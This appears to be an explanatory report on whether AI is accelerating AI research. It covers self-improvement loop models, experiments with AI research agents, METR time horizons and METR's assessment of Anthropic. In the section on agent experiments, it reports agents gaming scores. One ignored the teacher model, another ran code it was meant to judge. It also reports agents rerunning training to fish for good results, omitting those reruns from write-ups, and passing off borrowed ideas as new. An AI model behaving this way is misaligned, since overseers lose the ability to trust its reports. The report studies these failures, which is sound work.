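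Further training and changes to the scaffold avoid much of the wait between generations. Ord expects these short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes a system good at research. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold still runs on the same model. Chan and colleagues also consider it unclear how far developers can get by repeatedly improving one model. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to start with the shortest loops and move to longer ones as the gains run out. Generation times could then rise during a takeoff, although a singularity would require them to fall.

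The hardware loop may be getting longer too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. AI could shorten some of these delays, but Liu and colleagues point out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

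### When improvements amplify each other

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the same delay but asks whether one small extra improvement leads to larger improvements later or fades away. The answer depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that gets through testing, training and deployment into the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make research 4% more productive, but only half of this benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 1% harder. *R* is then 2, so the effect of the improvement grows from one round to the next, whereas it would shrink if *R* were below 1.

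The delay does not affect whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast the effect can grow. In Burtsev's model, an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per round, however much money or computing power the company adds. If a round takes half a year, an *R* of 2 allows a doubling every six months, while an *R* of 1.1 allows one every three and a half years at best. A loop could therefore become self-amplifying well before anyone sees progress speed up. Rapid progress also doesn't show that *R* is above 1, since heavy spending can produce it while *R* is below 1.

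Burtsev simulated several loops with a half-year delay. His capability scale runs from 0 today to a ceiling of 1. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Strength of the loop | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| *R* always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
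| *R* slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strongest loop simulated | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts. Burtsev took the 24-year starting point from surveys of experts. Nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ, so he chose the strengths of the loops to produce different kinds of growth. The comparison is still informative because, in the model, a loop that never amplifies itself brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, and a brief period with *R* just above 1 brings it forward by 71 years.

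In the strongest loop, the time between the two thresholds is shorter than the half-year delay, so all the feedback driving progress in that period comes from systems that were still below the AGI threshold. A delay in the loop does not guarantee a pause between capability levels, because improvements from earlier systems keep arriving.

Burtsev's model also suggests that a group of laboratories can amplify its own progress if they learn from each other's improvements, even when *R* is below 1 inside every laboratory. Watching one company may therefore not be enough to detect this. In his simulations, an open group put 20% less effort into research than closed laboratories did, but went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1.

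### Large jumps and short inspections

Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would deprive society of the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. Short generations avoid large jumps but leave less time to study each system. Suppose capability doubles every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. A laboratory that replaces its best system once a year has a year to study each one, but what its staff learn may not apply to a successor that is eight times as capable. If the laboratory replaces the system every week, each version is only about 4% more capable than the last. By the end of a six-week assessment, however, the newest system is six versions newer and 27% more capable than the one assessed. If capability grew ten times as fast, the newest system would be 11 times as capable as the one assessed.

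The newest system's lead depends mainly on the detection lag and the doubling time. The generation time determines whether that lead arrives in one jump or many steps. A rule that limits the size of each step could therefore fail badly. If every new system could be at most 20% more capable than the last, monthly replacements would allow a ninefold increase in a year and weekly ones a 13,000-fold increase. A limit on the increase per month, which Ord lists among possible restrictions, would allow the same yearly increase however often systems were replaced.

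*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that long training runs also give researchers more time to examine a model's internal workings while it is still learning, or to test it with situations that tempt it to misbehave. Changes to a scaffold don't provide this extra time. A company might not even count a changed scaffold as a new system, so many small changes could accumulate between assessments.

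Overseers would also find it hard to tell from the pace of improvements whether a takeoff had begun. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer with far more information than real overseers have. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows the original rate and what acceleration to look for. If each improvement makes software 10% more efficient, and the loop is as strong as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, their formula implies that the observer needs about 30 improvements to distinguish acceleration from steady progress with a 5% chance of error. By then efficiency has risen about 17-fold, and on average two thirds of the time to the singularity has passed. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs only about eight, but by then nearly nine tenths of the time has passed.

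Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He cautions that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a singularity, since the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. Overseers could still compare the reported times with how long their own reviews take, whether or not growth would ever become infinite.

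## Experiments in which AI agents did AI research

Forethought and Ord modelled what happens once AI systems can do all of AI research. In 2026 several groups tested how much of that research existing systems could do. They gave AI agents a research problem and a budget and left them to work for days. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a programming environment and rented chips, and that decides for itself what to do next. The agents did best when a computer could score every attempt, and much worse when they had to invent a method or judge whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

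### Problems with an automatic score

The most striking success concerns weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by letting a weak model teach a stronger one, and then measure how much of the stronger model's potential the poor teaching brings out:

share of the gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

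*W* is the weak teacher's score, *S* is the strong model's score after learning from that teacher, and *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If *W* is 60, *S* is 75 and *C* is 80, the strong model has recovered 75% of the gap between *W* and *C*.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and could share findings on a forum and submit methods to a server for scoring. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents devised the experiments. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

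The agents worked about 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 112 for two people working eight-hour days, so the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher. But each agent-hour cost only $22, and a company can add agents much more easily than it can hire researchers.

The agents developed their methods on chat tasks with two small models, and the methods worked less well elsewhere. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming, which was still double the human result. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics and made the programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was a single trial with simple scoring, so other methods might have done better. Still, agents that can repeatedly test ideas on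 the same data will tend to find tricks that work only on that data.

Some of the agents also cheated. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to get the strong model to predict whether code was correct, but ran the code instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

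The experiment also provides some evidence on Trammell's worry that identical AI researchers would have the same biases. Anthropic suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the two researchers. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

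Anthropic's code-optimisation test requires even less judgement. The company sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and the model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about threefold to 52-fold in under a year. A skilled person reaches a fourfold speedup within a working day, but this comparison is only a rough guide to the model's lead, because a person with a week might get much further.

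Agents have also worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models the task without internet access, so they could not copy other entrants. The starting code needed 3,290 training steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing and running experiments and at interpreting noisy results. None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and every technique in the winning entries resembled a published one.

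OpenAI has come closer to testing whether an AI system can help build its successor. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol further trained another model, Luna, from a brief and rather vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. However, Luna was a smaller model rather than a successor, and OpenAI left the episode out of GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, where it reports the model's abilities and risks.

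### Choosing the next step

Research decisions are seldom scored individually. Anthropic tried to measure the judgement behind them by comparing the next steps models suggested with those its researchers took. Where a researcher had taken a detour, the Claude model that acted as judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. Where the researcher had made a strong move, it rated the models' suggestions better about 20% of the time.

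Taken at face value, these figures mean that following the model would be better only if researchers chose badly at least two thirds of the time. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge was comparing an untried plan with a path whose outcome was available to it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 51% on the same 129 detours five months earlier. The rise is more informative than either figure alone, but each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points because there are so few detours.

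Other evidence also suggests that models have some research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), in which models sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. But choosing between two existing ideas is easier than thinking of a good one.

### Inventing a training method

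*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of invention in which Epoch AI chose a recent human discovery that the models had never seen and gave them the problem it solved. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on. They had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

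On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. For example, if the existing method scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would score 51.5. Even that small gain seems to have come from techniques the model already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

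Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported more success than they had. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. A company that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

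Epoch AI set a high standard by comparing the models with a successful published paper, since most human attempts to invent a better training method presumably fail too. It did not compare them with researchers given the same 3,000 hours. The experiment therefore shows that the models could not reliably match a good human discovery, but it does not show how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

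The models had trouble carrying out a complicated idea correctly, as well as thinking of one. By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, which described the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still scored below the original SDPO.

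### Two papers graded by researchers who had answered the same question

An open-ended study is harder to grade than a training method. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, and in 2025 one of three such papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

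In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and researchers who wrote that paper grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

Researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 to run itself and its helper agents, a separate budget for chips, and full internet access.

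The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

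On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the paper on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the graders' own first ideas. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after one or two bad results, and presented the failures as findings. In the second paper, the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called a "huge leap".

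The agents also managed their time and money badly. In the personas study, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could see the balance and their own reviews still recommended rejection. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments using GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it and saw nearly all the same failures.

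They found no hidden or misrepresented results, in contrast to Epoch AI's experiment. One possible reason is that these agents had to satisfy reviewers who rewarded honesty about weaknesses, while Epoch AI's agents had to raise a number. Too few experiments exist to test that explanation.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach, and had co-authored the evaluation. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections, given the low scores, but the scores don't show how agents would do on research that needs less originality. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at frontier laboratories is open-ended in this way.

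### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon summarises many tests in one number, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running.

emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains how METR timed the tasks. It paid people to attempt them, with bonuses for speed or success and a limit of eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if two people took one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

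*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *P* is one half. With a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, a model completes 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. It reaches at least 80% reliability only on tasks of up to two hours.

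The table combines the values in emptysqua.re's account, the values Clark (2026) lists by year in *Automating AI Research*, and METR's latest result.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

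The last value comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks with checkable answers, so comparing the last two rows does not give a reliable growth rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew a little over threefold a year. If the faster rate continued, models would complete half of month-long tasks of this kind by late 2027. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

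The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people's times differ, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they really are.

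The time a task takes a human also doesn't always reflect how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rise in time horizons from 4 to 40 minutes between 2023 and 2024 probably overstates the progress in those years, but more recent gains are at lengths that track difficulty more closely.

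METR is also struggling to find tasks that are hard enough. If a model completes almost all of them, METR can't tell how long tasks would have to be for the model's success rate to fall to half. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set nearly saturated. Testing longer horizons requires tasks that take people several days, and timing enough people on such tasks is slow and expensive. For some tasks, METR has to estimate how long a person would take because nobody it tested succeeded.

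When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated certain attempts. Excluding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, as R&D World reported, and gave a horizon of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

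### Work that a program cannot score

Kinniment and colleagues therefore added more open-ended tasks. At coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are improving at work that is harder to score. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

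Results from ordinary work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons predicted from the same index. At 80% reliability, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the prediction, since Naam did not use METR's measurements. But real projects often have unclear goals and depend on unwritten knowledge, and METR's scored tasks largely leave out these difficulties.

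### The dispute over research judgement

Sceptics expect AI agents' weak judgement about what to research to slow the development of their successors. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly separate good attempts from bad ones, which may be why models have advanced so fast in coding. A poor choice of research problem may not show for months, and even then it is hard to know what a better choice would have produced. If people had to keep making these choices, they would limit the pace of research no matter how many agents ran experiments.

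The history of AI gives this view some support. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains in training efficiency up to 2023 to two changes, one of which was the shift to the transformer. Original ideas have also helped in the NanoGPT competition. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers, which people developed in 2024 and which cut the training time by 21%. An agent that only tunes existing methods might have missed both the transformer and Muon.

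Anthropic replies that inventions like the transformer arrive years apart, and that agents are already good at the incremental work in between. Some agents also execute known ideas better than people do. For instance, the AI system TTT-Discover made a piece of code used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold run over 15% faster than the best human version. Experts said its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers "but executed better".

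In Anthropic's cautious reading, AI never learns to choose good problems, but agents do the rest of the work, so people can spend nearly all their time choosing. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5%, and AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times as fast. The limit would be 11 times at 9% and 100 times at 1%. This reading allows a very large one-time acceleration but not, by itself, a self-sustaining loop, because research could not exceed the limit until AI took over some of the choosing. The true limit is probably lower, because more experiments give people more results to interpret, and Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than they can pursue.

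Large numbers of experiments might also make up for poor judgement. Anthropic suggests that its nine agents succeeded at weak-to-strong supervision partly by trying many ideas. This worked because each trial used small models and the whole project cost only $18,000. At the scale of a frontier model, a single bad experiment can occupy a large share of a company's chips, and good judgement is largely knowing which experiments to skip. Weak judgement and a shortage of chips would therefore make each other worse. If small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, as Whitfill and Wu's more optimistic case requires, agents could choose badly most of the time and still make progress.

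Anthropic's less cautious reading is that judgement is another skill models will acquire in time, as they learned to explain jokes. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, developers could use AI reviewers to score open-ended work and train agents on those scores. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The agents' reviewer also mixed the most serious flaws in with minor ones. Researchers could test such reviewers on a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers, which would cost much less than having agents write new ones.

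Newer models may already do better than the ones in these experiments. Kirgis and colleagues ran their main tests on Opus 4.8 and planned to repeat them with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Companies have since replaced all of these models. Epoch AI will need a new human discovery each time it repeats its test, because the next models' training data will include the last one. An expert also needs days to grade one open-ended paper, while a program can score a coding task in seconds. If models began to show good research judgement, outside evaluators could take months to confirm it.

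## METR's measurement of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to measure how much faster AI agents let the company improve its models, which tests on set problems can't show. Until then, most of the public evidence had come from Anthropic itself.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of new code, that code per engineer had risen eightfold, and that research staff estimated a fourfold output. None of these figures is a speedup factor, which is how many times faster AI capability is improving than in a stated earlier period.

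### Eight times as much code

As a formula, Amdahl's law is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and *s* is how many times faster it has become. If coding took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the speedup is 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

The law assumes that researchers do the same work as before, but when coding gets faster they can write more code. Suppose code and all other work are equally important and can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code then raises a researcher's output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times. If code could not replace any other work, researchers who divided their time sensibly would never write more than twice as much as before, however fast coding became. The eightfold increase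 therefore suggests that code can partly replace other work, or that much of the extra code adds little.

Some of Claude's code probably adds little. In METR's trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range from 1.2 to 2.6. If Claude's code is equally wordy, and half of what remains is barely useful, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.2-fold and the gain in research output falls to about 1.5-fold.

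Anthropic also describes work that would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if nobody would have done it otherwise, Anthropic did not save four years of research.

Anthropic later counted whole pieces of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, and their share reached 26% in August. If that share is measured by the time people would have needed, and the supervised work now takes them no time, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.35 times. At 90% the speedup would be tenfold, so further increases in the share could have a much larger effect.

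### What staff mean by "four times as productive"

Ryan Greenblatt points out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain could mean several things. AI might be as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. It might only be as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because large teams are hard to coordinate. Or the tasks employees did in a given week might have taken four times as long without AI, which is worth less still if they chose some of those tasks only because AI made them easy.

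People are also bad at estimating such gains. METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but measuring their effect has become harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to join a new trial because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people AI helps most. Task times are also unreliable when a developer runs several agents at once.

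When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In a separate review in May 2026, METR judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

Greenblatt also estimated how much a true fourfold speedup of staff would accelerate AI progress. In his formula, progress in algorithms is proportional to

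*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup>

where *L* is how many times faster staff work and *K* is the growth in computing power for experiments. With *K* unchanged, a fourfold *L* makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which the staff speedup does not affect. Overall progress therefore becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

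He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to his guess of the staff speedup in spring 2026, the claimed fourfold speedup and a tenfold speedup.

| Speedup of staff | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt's formula gives that result only if the exponent for labour is about 0.25. He thought a fivefold speedup of staff would be enough, so the same survey answer could mean that Anthropic was far from doubling its pace or very close to it.

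### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to avoid this problem by measuring progress directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

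Anthropic also offered measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's summary (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments like this one, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety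 research, so outsiders can't learn from the assessment whether safety work is getting enough computing power to keep up.

### Reading the capability index

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index puts models and benchmarks on one scale by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. In its simplest form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

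score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C*−*D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the estimates use many overlapping tests, researchers can compare models that never took the same ones. Anthropic's version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores do not match Epoch AI's public ones.

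METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

The result depends on how METR analyses the scores, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

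A large jump can also look like a change in speed. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. Scores for internal models are evidence against this, because they kept rising quickly after that jump. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. The jump would then account for part of the 1.9, and it might not happen again.

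Such differences take time to detect. A company that gains 29 points a year instead of 15 gains only about 3.5 extra points in three months. Two versions that dprkay believes are the same underlying model at different stages of training differ by about half that much. METR published its estimate a year after the apparent change in October 2025, and few outsiders will ever have access as good as METR's.

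The index is also becoming somewhat less able to measure strong models. Suppose a model already scores 99.3% on a benchmark. A gain in capability that would raise a weaker model from 50% to 73% would raise this one only to about 99.8%, and a few faulty questions could hide the difference. METR lists this growing saturation among the weaknesses of its data. METR is also uncertain how closely progress on the tests, which are mostly well-specified tasks, follows progress on other work.

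### Separating AI from other causes

Progress can speed up because a company uses more chips, hires more people, gets more help from AI or finds a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing, but steady growth was already part of the earlier trend and can't explain why progress moved above it. This argument alone doesn't rule out faster growth in the number of chips used for experiments as a cause.

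METR also had Anthropic's staff numbers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. If so, hiring cannot explain the change either.

That leaves AI and new training methods. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of it, "perhaps ≈80%". With progress at twice the old rate, 80% of the increase is a speedup of about 1.8 from AI alone. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7, which comes from applying the same share to the index estimate of 1.9. If the true overall speedup were 1.3, AI's share would be a speedup of only 1.24.

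In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation, that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025.

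Public data support the first half of this argument. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated relative to the trend since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. The argument might also help explain METR's lower figure for all developers, since the earlier trend for that group already included OpenAI's acceleration.

It does not rule out a large contribution from AI. A new training method could have started the acceleration, and AI help could have sustained it once the easiest gains from the method were used up. METR thinks something like this happened, but according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

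### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms, other key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

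This affects some of METR's conclusions much more than others. Outsiders can draw different trend lines through the published scores and dispute the 1.9, as dprkay did, but they can't examine the basis for the 80% or for METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion bears directly on whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

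METR's judgement is still valuable. Its staff saw data that no other outside group has described, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might have interpreted it differently. One remedy would be to let a second group of evaluators read the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand to see it.

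METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. An evaluator in this position can report that evidence is missing, but it depends on the company's goodwill for the next set of data.

### How much faster the staff would have to be

Cotra uses METR's result to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs. If the growth of training runs has not sped up and two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, then algorithms must improve (2 − 1/3) / (2/3), or 2.5, times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

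If labour and experiments contribute equally to algorithmic progress and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

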